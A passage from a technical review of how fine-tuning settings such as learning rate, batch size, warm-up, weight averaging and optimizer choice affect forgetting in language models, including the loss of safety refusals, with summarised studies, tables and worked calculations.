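If D is large, all features respond at about the same speed. With D = 10, a feature of strength 0 has a speed factor of 10 and one of strength 2 has a factor of 10.8. In this case, called the lazy regime, the network behaves much like a linear model and fits the new data through small changes spread over many features. If D is only 0.1, the factors are 0.1 and 4.0, so the feature of strength 2 responds 40 times as fast as the one of strength 0. In this case, called the rich regime, training reshapes the set of features, and strong old features that the new data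 do not support can shrink quickly.

Each step multiplies D by exactly 1 − η²g². If the slope g stays at 1, ten steps at a learning rate η of 0.1 reduce D by about 10%, while two steps at 0.5 reduce it by 44%, although both cover the same gradient-flow time. Large steps therefore push the network towards the rich regime. This agrees with earlier theory by Even and colleagues, which Rofin and colleagues cite.

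When two runs had the same learning rate but started at different sharpness, the one that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. In a diagonal network, step size alone can provably change which of several perfect solutions a run reaches, though such a network is far simpler than a transformer.

### Why a high rate can help in pretraining and hurt later

Higher peak learning rates in pretraining reduced later forgetting in experiments by Watts and colleagues, whereas higher rates in fine-tuning increase it. The two rates affect different factors in the damage estimate, ½‖Δ‖²κ. A higher pretraining rate lowers κ, the curvature of the old loss, by keeping training out of sharp regions, while a higher fine-tuning rate increases ‖Δ‖, the size of the change in the weights.

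Suppose a later run moves the weights a distance of 1 and the curvature along that path is 4, so the damage is 2. If doubling the pretraining rate halves the curvature, the damage falls to 1. If doubling the fine-tuning rate doubles the distance instead, the damage rises to 8. (At matched loss the increase would be smaller, since the faster run would stop sooner.)

A high fine-tuning rate may well steer the run towards flat regions too, but these are flat for the new task's loss and not necessarily for the old one. The rich regime is also riskier in fine-tuning than in training from random weights, where the model has no useful features to lose, because fine-tuning can overwrite features that took trillions of tokens to learn.

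Rofin and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning learning rate and varied the checkpoint. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the rate. Steps overshot the lowest loss more readily and produced more drift. A rate that was safe for one checkpoint may therefore be too high for the next release of the same model.

Some evidence goes against the pretraining half of this explanation. Rofin and colleagues resumed the pretraining of SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness did not rise in either run, and if anything it fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that using a different data mixture from SmolLM3's original one interfered.

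### Biased forgetting

An earlier study found a similar pattern in safety-related tasks. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on a capability task and a safety task, one after the other. The capability tasks tested science or common sense. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), and responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The researchers tried all nine pairs in both orders, with 100 training steps for each task.

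In every pair, the task trained first lost more performance when it was the safety task than when it was the capability task. The average losses were about 18 and 4 percentage points, respectively. The safety losses varied widely, with BBQ accuracy falling by 43 points after training on science questions and SaFeRDialogues never losing more than about 4 points.

Losses also differed between demographic groups, which an average safety score would not show. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the loss for one group minus the overall loss on the task. The largest gap was 10 points, for statements about Muslims, in a model trained first to recognise toxicity and then to answer common-sense questions.

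Raising the learning rate of the second task increased forgetting of the first. Raising the rate of the first task reduced later forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues, much as a high pretraining rate does. The opposite happened for ToxiGen, possibly because the model barely learned the task at the lowest rate and so had less to forget. Accuracy on ToxiGen was 73% at a rate of 0.000001 and 91% at 0.00002.

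Ung and colleagues suggest that some tasks are more fragile because of curvature. The loss was sharper after training on BBQ or ToxiGen than after the capability tasks, and across the six tasks sharpness explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Six tasks are too few to rule out other explanations, such as similar answer formats. None of the tasks measured refusals, and the runs were matched by number of steps rather than by loss. Retraining with 5% of the original safety data restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the second task had mainly suppressed the knowledge.

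### How low the rate can go

A learning rate near zero would preserve almost all of a model's existing behaviour but teach it almost nothing, so the choice depends on how far the rate can be lowered before the new task suffers. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that it can be lowered further than many earlier studies had assumed. They fine-tuned models for up to 20 epochs on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked reasoning. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score, then tested it on instruction following, mathematics and, for the two Qwen models, coding. Scores are in per cent.

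| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General tests, rate 0.000001 | General tests, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

Gemma gives the clearest comparison, because its low-rate run learned the new task slightly better and scored 41 points higher on the general tests. At the low rate, the Qwen models scored 3 to 5 points lower on the new task but 24 to 29 points higher on the general tests.

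The damage was milder on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Lin and colleagues suggest that short answers are less demanding than long chains of reasoning or code. Rofin and colleagues' six tests were all multiple choice, so they may have understated the damage high learning rates do to longer answers.

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They treat each update as moving the model's probabilities part of the way towards those in the training data:

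q_new ∝ q^(1−λ) p^λ,

where q is the model's probability for a word, p is the data's, and λ is the effective step size. If there are only two possible words and the model gives one of them probability 0.1 where the data give it 0.9, a step with λ = ½ moves the model to 0.5. Under several assumptions, they show that a run which improves the new task by Δ* raises the loss on general text by at most

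k₁Δ* + k₂Δ*²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps tighten the bound, but only its second term. The first remains however low the rate is. Since this is an upper limit, it also doesn't prove that the smaller-step run will forget less in any particular case.

The same theory predicts that the largest safe step shrinks as the training answers contain more "hard" tokens, which are words or word pieces that the model gives a low probability. If an answer has four times as many, the safe step is half as large. This fits the paper's results on ESCI, a dataset of shopping searches. When the training answers contained only a product label, a learning rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001, but the lower rate did better when the answers also included reasoning.

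Low learning rates work less well when the training data contain a lot of new information. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught two models facts about 200 invented authors. For Qwen3-4B, a small rate reduced the average drop in score on four general tests from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%, compared with 83.5% for standard fine-tuning. Accuracy was 53.5% before training, so the small rate produced less than half the gain of standard fine-tuning.

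A schedule called FINCH sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of a running average of the training loss. With a base rate of 0.00001, the rate is 0.000005 when the average loss is 4 and 0.00005 when it is 0.04. The rate is therefore low while the data are unfamiliar and rises as the model begins to fit them. FINCH reached 83.3% accuracy on the new facts, and the average general score rose by 0.1 points. In Llama-3-8B, standard fine-tuning cut the instruction-following score by 21.7 points, whereas FINCH left it unchanged and achieved almost the same accuracy on the new facts.

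The justification for FINCH is a proof that one step of SGD raises the old loss by at most C₁η√ℓ + C₂η²ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on the current batch and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof works because a small loss implies a small gradient. But the experiments used AdamW, which divides out most of the gradient's size, so its steps don't shrink with the loss in the same way. The experimental results are therefore stronger evidence for FINCH than the proof is.

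The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because their tasks differ. MedCalc mostly asks a model to apply skills it partly has, and Lin and colleagues found that most words in its worked answers were already easy for the models to predict. Facts about invented people, however, can't be inferred from anything. Low rates also need more time to work. Gemma's best MedCalc score at the lowest rate came at about the twelfth epoch, so a developer who stopped after two or three would have underestimated that rate. A rate can still be too low when the dataset is large, as in a run on 395,000 mathematics problems where a model trained at 0.0000005 didn't learn the task well.

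Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. Finding it requires trying several rates, giving the slow runs enough steps, and testing saved checkpoints on both the new task and the old behaviours. Comparing training methods requires the same sweep. Liu and colleagues showed that an apparent advantage of LoRA over full fine-tuning can disappear once full fine-tuning is also tried at lower rates.

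### The first steps

Drift depends on the learning rate most strongly at the beginning of a run, so warm-up, the gradual increase of the rate over the first steps, is a natural precaution. Warm-up also shrinks Adam's first step, which is otherwise large. At that step, Adam's running averages contain only one gradient, so their ratio is plus or minus one and every weight moves by the full learning rate. In a model with seven billion weights, a rate of 0.00001 gives a first step of length 0.84, while the complete Alpaca run described earlier moved its model by 3.1. Warming up over 20 steps cuts the first step to about 0.04.

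In *A Better Start*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that large early steps can throw a model out of the safety basin, the stable region around its pretrained weights, and that warm-up keeps it inside. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model for classifying text, with Adam at a peak learning rate of 0.0001. Adding warm-up raised accuracy from 50.5% to 90.2% on a two-way question-matching task and from 31.8% to 84.4% on a three-way inference task. On a third task, recognising paraphrases, it changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

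Without warm-up, scores on the first two tasks were close to guessing, so those runs had failed to learn. Warm-up can therefore prevent training from failing at a high learning rate. Chen, Wen and colleagues measured only accuracy on the new tasks, so their results don't show whether warm-up also protects old behaviours in a run that would have trained successfully without it.

They also designed an adaptive warm-up that raises the learning rate faster while the loss responds smoothly to the increases, and more slowly when the response becomes erratic. It raised average accuracy over four tasks from 89.7% to 91.1% in a one-billion-weight Llama model trained with LoRA. FINCH has a similar effect in a different way, since the loss is usually highest at the start.

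### Effects that the learning rate mixes together

Matching runs on training loss suits the study of implicit bias, but developers want good performance on new examples. A run with a low learning rate needs more steps to reach a given loss and may see each example more often, so some of the drop in loss could come from memorisation. Lin et al. and Prashant et al. tested on new examples but did not match the runs' training losses. Low rates reduced forgetting under both designs, so the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of design.

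A harder problem is that changing the learning rate changes both the size of the steps and how much gradient noise accumulates. The drift argument and the algebra of the diagonal network describe the effect of step size. Rofin and colleagues kept the batch size at 256 throughout, and their diagonal network also used small batches, so neither experiment separates the two effects.

With plain SGD, the squared distance that noise adds over a given gradient-flow time is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Raising the learning rate and batch size tenfold would therefore leave the noise about the same while making the steps ten times larger. If the high-rate run still forgot more at matched loss, the larger steps would be the cause. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be noise, and a developer could reduce forgetting by using larger batches without lowering the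 rate.

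## Choosing the batch size: gradient noise and the loss of refusals

A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient and leaves fewer steps in each pass over the data. Kim and colleagues prevented most of the loss of refusals on Dolly by changing the batch size, learning rate and related settings, and either effect could have contributed.

### How much noise a run contains

Suppose the gradients of single examples for one weight have a standard deviation of 4. The average over B independent examples has a standard deviation of 4/√B, which is 1 for a batch of 16 and 0.5 for a batch of 64. The learning rate multiplies this noise along with the rest of the gradient.

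Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, combined the two settings into one "noise scale" for SGD. With learning rate η, N training examples and batch size B, it is

η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B.

The noise scale includes N because this derivation sums the loss over all N examples. Language-model training usually averages the loss instead, which makes the noise scale η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Multiplying both by the same factor leaves the noise scale unchanged, which is known as the linear scaling rule. In a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, the batch size with the best test accuracy was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude.

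(Other researchers use "gradient noise scale" for the variance of the gradient divided by its squared length, as in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025). That quantity helps to judge how large a batch is worth using, and its formula does not contain the learning rate.)

### Random drift

When a random step moves the weights in a direction where the new task's loss curves upwards, the gradient pulls them back. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes how the spread of the weights in such directions settles at a size proportional to √η. Random steps accumulate in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the gradient there is too small to pull the weights back.

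Let s be the position along a nearly flat direction, and σ² the variance of single-example gradients along it. Each SGD step moves s by a random amount with variance η²σ²/B. The variances of independent steps add up, so after T steps the expected squared displacement is η²σ²T/B. If the old behaviour's loss has curvature h along s, the second-order estimate gives

expected damage = ½hσ² × η²T/B.

The effect of batch size depends on what else stays fixed. For runs with the same ηT, which make about the same progress on the new task, the damage is proportional to η/B. For runs with the same number of epochs, T is proportional to 1/B, so the damage is proportional to η²/B². Doubling the batch therefore halves the damage at equal progress and quarters it at equal epochs, but in the second case the run has also learned less.

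This derivation assumes that batches are independent, but training software usually shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. If each example's gradient stayed constant, the gradient noise would cancel exactly by the end of the epoch. In practice the gradients change as the weights move, so the noise cancels only partially.

The noise must also reach directions that have little or no effect on the new task's loss. When a model's predicted probabilities match the data, the variance of the gradients along any direction equals the curvature of the loss there, so a perfectly flat direction receives no noise. The damage would have to come from directions with slight curvature, enough to produce some noise but too little to pull the weights back before the run ends.

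### Why Adam needs a different rule

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, analysed Adam when noise makes up most of the gradient. Adam then divides each weight's gradient by about σ/√B, so the random part of each step has a standard deviation of about η, whatever the batch size. After T steps, the accumulated random part has a variance of about η²T. The useful part of each step is proportional to η√B, because a larger batch makes the divisor smaller.

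If the batch grows by a factor of κ, one epoch has 1/κ as many steps. The square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by √κ, which keeps both the progress and the random drift the same. Malladi and colleagues prove that runs scaled this way approximate the same random process, as long as Adam's averaging settings change too. For a batch four times as large, β₁ would go from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996.

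The table applies both sets of formulas to a dataset of 16,000 examples. Progress and expected damage are relative to the first row.

| Learning rate | Batch | Epochs | Steps | SGD progress | SGD damage | Adam progress | Adam damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 16 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00002 | 64 | 1 | 250 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.000005 | 16 | 4 | 4,000 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
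| 0.00004 | 64 | 1 | 250 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00008 | 64 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The fourth row follows the square-root rule and the last row the linear rule. With Adam, the linear rule quadruples the damage.

In the first row, each weight drifts by about 0.00002 × √1,000, or 0.00063, under Adam. If the weights drift independently and the curvatures of the refusal loss along them add up to 100,000, the expected damage is a KL divergence of 0.02, which can change the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points. In the second and third rows, the divergence is 0.005 and the limit is 5 points.

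Adam also makes random drift more plausible in weights that the new task hardly uses, because even tiny gradients produce steps of ordinary size.

Evidence for the square-root rule is mixed, and none of the tests described here measured forgetting. In Malladi and colleagues' language-model experiments, small-batch and large-batch runs scaled by the rule ended with perplexities within 0.5 of each other. *OpenGNS* (2026) reports nearly identical noise measurements when the batch grew fourfold and the learning rate doubled. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found no benefit from applying the rule as the batch grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best learning rate for LoRA rose by about 17% per doubling of the batch in smaller Qwen models and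 not at all in Llama models, whereas the rule predicts a 41% rise.

### Noise can also favour flat regions

Besides making the weights wander, noise can push them in a consistent direction. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied SGD with fresh random errors in the training labels at every step. They proved that it heads towards a stationary point of

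L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B,

where σ² is now the variance of the label errors. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The mechanism resembles self-stabilization at the edge of stability, with noise driving the swings.

The earlier model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has loss (ab − 1)²/2. At (2, 0.5) the loss is zero, so training without noise leaves the weights there. The Hessian's eigenvalues add up to a² + b², which is 4.25 at that point and 2 at (1, 1). Label noise therefore moves the weights along the curve ab = 1 towards (1, 1), where the new task's loss is flattest. If an old behaviour worked best at a = 2 and its loss has curvature h, moving to a = 1 raises that loss by h/2.

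Ordinary gradient noise disappears once a model fits every example perfectly, so it would not move the weights from (2, 0.5). Language models rarely fit that well in one epoch. Many continuations of a text are plausible, but the data contain only one, which acts somewhat like label noise. Later epochs repeat the same continuations, so the resemblance to label noise weakens.

In a short run with SGD, this push probably does less damage than random drift. The push moves the weights a distance proportional to η²T/B, and its damage grows as the square of that distance. The damage from random drift is proportional to η²T/B, so it is the larger of the two when η²T/B is small.

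### The experiments by Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, and added Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 for comparison. Their standard recipe was full fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8 on each of two GPUs. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs, up to a total of ten. The table gives the percentage of 520 requests that got a harmful response.

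| Model and training data | Standard settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 15.96 | 4.62 | 2.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.46 | 8.08 | 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.46 | 13.27 | 3.08 |
| Phi-3, Dolly | 49.04 | 18.27 | 1.54 |

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced harmful answers. For Llama-2 trained on Dolly, the best settings also raised the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, from 4.46 to 4.89. When the model was trained on Alpaca instead, the score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Some of the safety gain may come from general caution, because scores on complicated but harmless requests fell by 5 to 9 points in the three models trained on Dolly.

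The effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. At 0.00005, the harmful-response rate stayed high regardless of the number of epochs. At a lower learning rate, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, while usefulness stayed similar or improved. Random drift can't explain that fall, because drift only grows with more steps. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that Qi and colleagues found a small decrease in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while another study found a general increase. It also warns that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with one group of settings.

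### The same settings with different data

Fine-tuning on ORCA without any special settings produced a harmful-response rate of 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one epoch takes nearly the same number of steps as one epoch of the smaller ORCA set. Under the Adam formula, random drift depends only on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the smaller ORCA run should have done about as much damage as Dolly, but the test detected no damage from it.

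The data must therefore affect where the weights go, either through the average gradient or through the directions where the noise is concentrated. Kim and colleagues compared each dataset with a collection of safety examples. ORCA was the most similar, scoring 0.013 against 0.002 for Dolly, but they considered even ORCA's score too low to explain the result.

The choice of examples within Dolly also matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divided the dataset into five subsets by predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each. At every learning rate tested, harmful answers declined steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest. Lower learning rates produced fewer harmful answers, and at 0.00001 the model trained on the riskiest subset had a harmful-response rate of only 13.9%.

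### What weight averaging does

The lowest rates in the table for Kim and colleagues' experiments came from an exponential moving average of the weights, which follows the rule

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current weights.

After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2's harmful-response rate was 10.19% with m = 0.01, 2.70% with m = 0.25 and zero with m = 0.4, but at m = 0.4 its MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. Kim and colleagues suggest that the average preserves safety knowledge from the original weights.

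The printed rule can't do this for long, because after ten steps with m = 0.25 the original weights make up only about one millionth of the average, which is then almost the same as the current weights. If training instead continues from the average after every step, the rule makes each update a quarter smaller, as a lower learning rate would. Neither reading explains why averaging every five steps was so much less effective, at 12.12%. The software may have done something different from the printed formula.

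Blending the final weights with the original ones is easier to interpret. An equal blend halves the weight change and reduces the second-order damage to a quarter. Kim and colleagues found that such blends lowered the harmful-response rate while usefulness stayed fairly steady.

Giving equal weight to every checkpoint in a run reduces the expected damage from random drift to a third and the damage from steady movement in one direction to a quarter, so a benefit from averaging would not show that noise caused the damage.

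### Does noise explain the lost refusals?

Accumulating the gradients from four batches of 16 should give the same update as one batch of 64, apart from rounding and differences in how the software averages answers of unequal length. The accumulation results therefore repeat the batch-size results and share their weakness, because accumulation also leaves fewer updates per epoch.

The weights may simply have moved less in the larger-batch runs. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, one epoch over 5,000 examples took 625 updates with a batch of 8 and about 78 with a batch of 64, and smaller batches reached a lower loss. Kim and colleagues gave slower runs more epochs and compared MT-Bench scores, but equal scores don't guarantee that two models have learned Dolly equally well. They also found more harmful answers in models whose weights had moved further, which is expected under both explanations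 because gradient noise also moves the weights further.

The small size of the drift is a problem for the noise explanation. Kim and colleagues found that refusals disappeared when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the weights. At their standard settings, one epoch on Dolly has about 900 updates, so the Adam formula predicts a drift of about 0.0006 per weight. Spread evenly over all directions, this drift would do only about 2% as much second-order damage as the added noise. Gradient noise could explain the lost refusals only if it were concentrated in the directions that refusals depend on.

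A few unusual batches may cause much of the damage to refusals. Prashant and colleagues argue that batches with a high loss are especially likely to cause forgetting, and larger batches dilute high-loss examples. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, gradient clipping, which limits unusually large gradients, reduced Llama-2's harmful-response rate from 15.96% to 9.62%. A penalty on large weight changes reduced it only to 14.42%, and had no effect after training on Alpaca. The penalty may have been too weak, but one would expect it to help more if the only problem were how far the weights moved.

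The main scores also relied on refusal phrases. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the ranking was the same but the difference was less pronounced. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with the best settings.

### Newer experiments with small batches

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) report results that conflict with the advice to use large batches. In one comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions for two epochs, using AdamW and three seeds per setting. They measured forgetting on five other tests, two of which concern harmful requests.

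| Learning rate | Batch | Gain on MMLU | Average change on the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 128 | 9.3 points | −33.0 points |
| 0.00001 | 16 | 12.1 points | +0.6 points |

The SGD noise scale, η/B, was 1.6 times higher in the run that forgot nothing, so it ranks the two runs in the wrong order. The Adam formula ranks them correctly because it makes the damage at equal epochs proportional to η²/B, which was about three times higher in the run with severe forgetting. But a threefold difference only weakly explains a gap of more than 33 points, unless the worse run had crossed the edge of a basin.

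In their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with batches of 16, 32 and 64 and seven learning rates. Below the learning rate at which forgetting became severe, models trained with a batch of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, and forgot no more. At equal epochs, the formulas predict that a batch of 16 does four times as much damage as a batch of 64 under Adam, or sixteen times as much under SGD. Random drift may have been too small to detect in these runs. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that well-tuned batches as small as one example performed at least as well as large ones, including in fine-tuning, but it did not measure forgetting.

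Refusals could decline while general knowledge stayed intact. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on bar-exam questions with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00005, its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 77.2% to 65.2%, while its MMLU score changed by only 0.2 points. Neither the size of the weight change nor the training loss distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others, which suggests that the direction of the weight change mattered more than its size.

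Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch and searching over learning rates. If the average score on old capabilities falls by more than 2 points, the next run should use a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. They recommend trying a larger batch only after this search. When they applied the procedure to their existing results, it required testing 4 of the 21 settings for each task. It found the best setting for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the third.

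These experiments compared runs after a fixed number of epochs. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, instead trained small models on English and then on Spanish until all had the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns as training approached gradient flow. They varied the learning rate, not the batch size, so the noise and the step size shrank together. No published experiment seems to have measured refusals while varying batch size at matched loss.

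### Separating noise from distance

A method from Malladi and colleagues can change the gradient noise without changing the number of steps. At each step, one run would use the average of two batch gradients, ½g₁ + ½g₂, and the other would use 1.82g₁ − 0.82g₂. Both have the same expected value, but the second has eight times the noise variance. Adam would normally shrink the noisier run's steps, so both runs should use divisors recorded from a single reference run. If noise destroys refusals, the noisier model should refuse less at the same training loss, and the difference should hold across several seeds.

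A test that takes less compute is to start several runs from the same checkpoint, changing only the order of the data, and average their final weights. Averaging K runs divides the noise part of the second-order damage by K but leaves the part common to all the runs unchanged. Suppose each model has damage of 0.10. The average of four models would have damage of 0.055 if noise caused 0.06 of the original damage, and 0.10 if noise caused none of it. A developer who has already repeated a run with several seeds could do this test without further training.

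## Choosing the optimizer and the form of the update

The learning rate and batch size affect how far a run moves the weights and how much of that movement is random. The optimizer also affects the direction of the movement, because each optimizer measures the length of a step differently, and the best step of a given length depends on that measure. LoRA restricts the direction by allowing only low-rank changes to the weight matrices.

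### Three measures of length

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. Let G be the gradient for one such matrix. Subtracting a small change Δ from the weights lowers the loss by about ⟨G, Δ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Steepest descent chooses

the Δ that maximizes ⟨G, Δ⟩ subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ η.

If ‖Δ‖ is straight-line length, the answer points along G, as in SGD. If it is the largest entry, the answer is the sign-based version of Adam from the two-weight example, in which every weight moves by η. Muon measures Δ by its largest singular value. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. If G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions, Muon's step is ηUVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the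 singular values equal. O'Neill and colleagues explain that this measure suits a weight matrix because a change whose largest singular value is η can alter the output by at most η times the length of the input.

Suppose G has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). G stretches inputs along (1, 1) by 4 and inputs along (1, −1) by 2. The signs of its entries form a matrix of ones, which stretches (1, 1) by 2 and sends (1, −1) to zero. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which stretches both by 1. In the table, the three steps are scaled to the same Euclidean length. An old behaviour is assumed to depend on the output for one input of length 1, and the damage is half the squared change in that output.

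| Rule | Rows of the step | Stretch along (1, 1) | Stretch along (1, −1) | Damage if the old input is along (1, 1) | Damage if it is along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (0.67, 0.22), (0.22, 0.67) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Signs only | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Muon | (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three steps make similar progress on the new task, with ⟨G, Δ⟩ between 4.0 and 4.5. SGD moves the weights most in the directions where the new task's gradient is largest, while Muon moves them just as far in directions where the gradient is small. The sign step is harder to characterize because it depends on the signs of individual entries of G. If the lower-right entry were −1 instead of 3, the sign step would have two equal singular values, like Muon's.

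In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with about five rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iteration, which push all the singular values towards 1. It applies only to matrices inside the network, so Adam usually trains the remaining weights, such as the word embeddings.

### Why the pretraining optimizer might matter

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) analyses a single matrix W that must satisfy Wx = y for one input x. Starting from zero, the sign rule converges to the solution whose largest absolute entry is as small as possible, and Muon converges to the one whose largest singular value is as small as possible. Gradient descent would find the same solution as Muon here, because a gradient from one example has only one non-zero singular value, so Muon's equalizing step changes only the gradient's scale.

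They extend the model to fine-tuning on a second input z. Each optimizer then minimizes an upper bound on the damage to the old task, where the bound is expressed in that optimizer's norm. This doesn't explain why matching the optimizers would help, because in their formulas the ratio of the damage from the two optimizers depends only on x and z, not on which optimizer produced the starting weights.

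In a deep network, however, the inputs to each matrix come from earlier layers, which the pretraining optimizer has shaped. Liu and colleagues found that AdamW-trained models had sparser inputs than Muon-trained ones, meaning that fewer entries were large. If all four weights in a row of a matrix change by δ, the output changes by δ for the sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0), but by 2δ for (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same length. Adam's updates, which limit the change to each weight, therefore suit a model with sparse inputs. With Muon, the limit on the output change depends only on the input's length, so sparsity gives no such advantage. Liu and colleagues prove that matching is nearly optimal under four assumptions, including that pretraining gives the inputs exactly the form that the optimizer favours.

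The evidence for matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer is stronger for AdamW than for Muon. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Li, Gai and colleagues found that small models pretrained with AdamW had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned with AdamW, at every amount of pretraining data. For models pretrained with Muon, neither optimizer was consistently better, whereas Liu and colleagues had found an advantage for Muon. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one small AdamW-pretrained model and 2.1 times in another. Those runs had equal numbers of steps but may not have learned equal amounts.

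Li and colleagues also found that as pretraining data increased, Muon-pretrained models became a worse starting point for fine-tuning than AdamW-pretrained ones, even though Muon's pretraining loss was always lower. For fine-tuning on mathematics, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in models with 30 million weights, but at only 10 in models with 600 million. OLMo-2 7B was pretrained on more than 500 tokens per weight, so if the trend continues, Muon's disadvantage could be large in models of that size.

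Li and colleagues attribute this to Muon's predictions becoming less robust. For each word, they took the gap between the correct answer's score and the average wrong answer's score, then divided it by the spread of the wrong answers' scores. Across 72 checkpoints, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of random weight noise a model could tolerate. Their proof is less relevant to practice because it compares Muon with gradient descent after a single step. When they replaced gradient descent with the sign rule, which is closer to AdamW, Muon still had the higher ratio at every data size they tried.

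### What switching to Muon did to Llama 2

Qu and colleagues pretrained two models with 561 million weights each, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity on held-out articles as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
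| Full, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

The optimizer that matched pretraining did better than the mismatched one under full fine-tuning. LoRA narrowed the gap from 0.023 to 0.014 for one model and from 0.009 to 0.002 for the other, partly because the matching optimizer did worse with LoRA. For the Adam-pretrained model, both LoRA runs did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with the mismatched optimizer.

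These scores measure learning. To measure forgetting, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 mathematics problems and then gave it five tests of science and common sense. Full fine-tuning lowered its average score on those tests from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. The model also learned less with Muon, scoring 57.4% on school mathematics compared with 61.7% with Adam. With LoRA, the mathematics scores were almost equal, and the average on the five tests was 57.7% with Adam and 56.9% with Muon.

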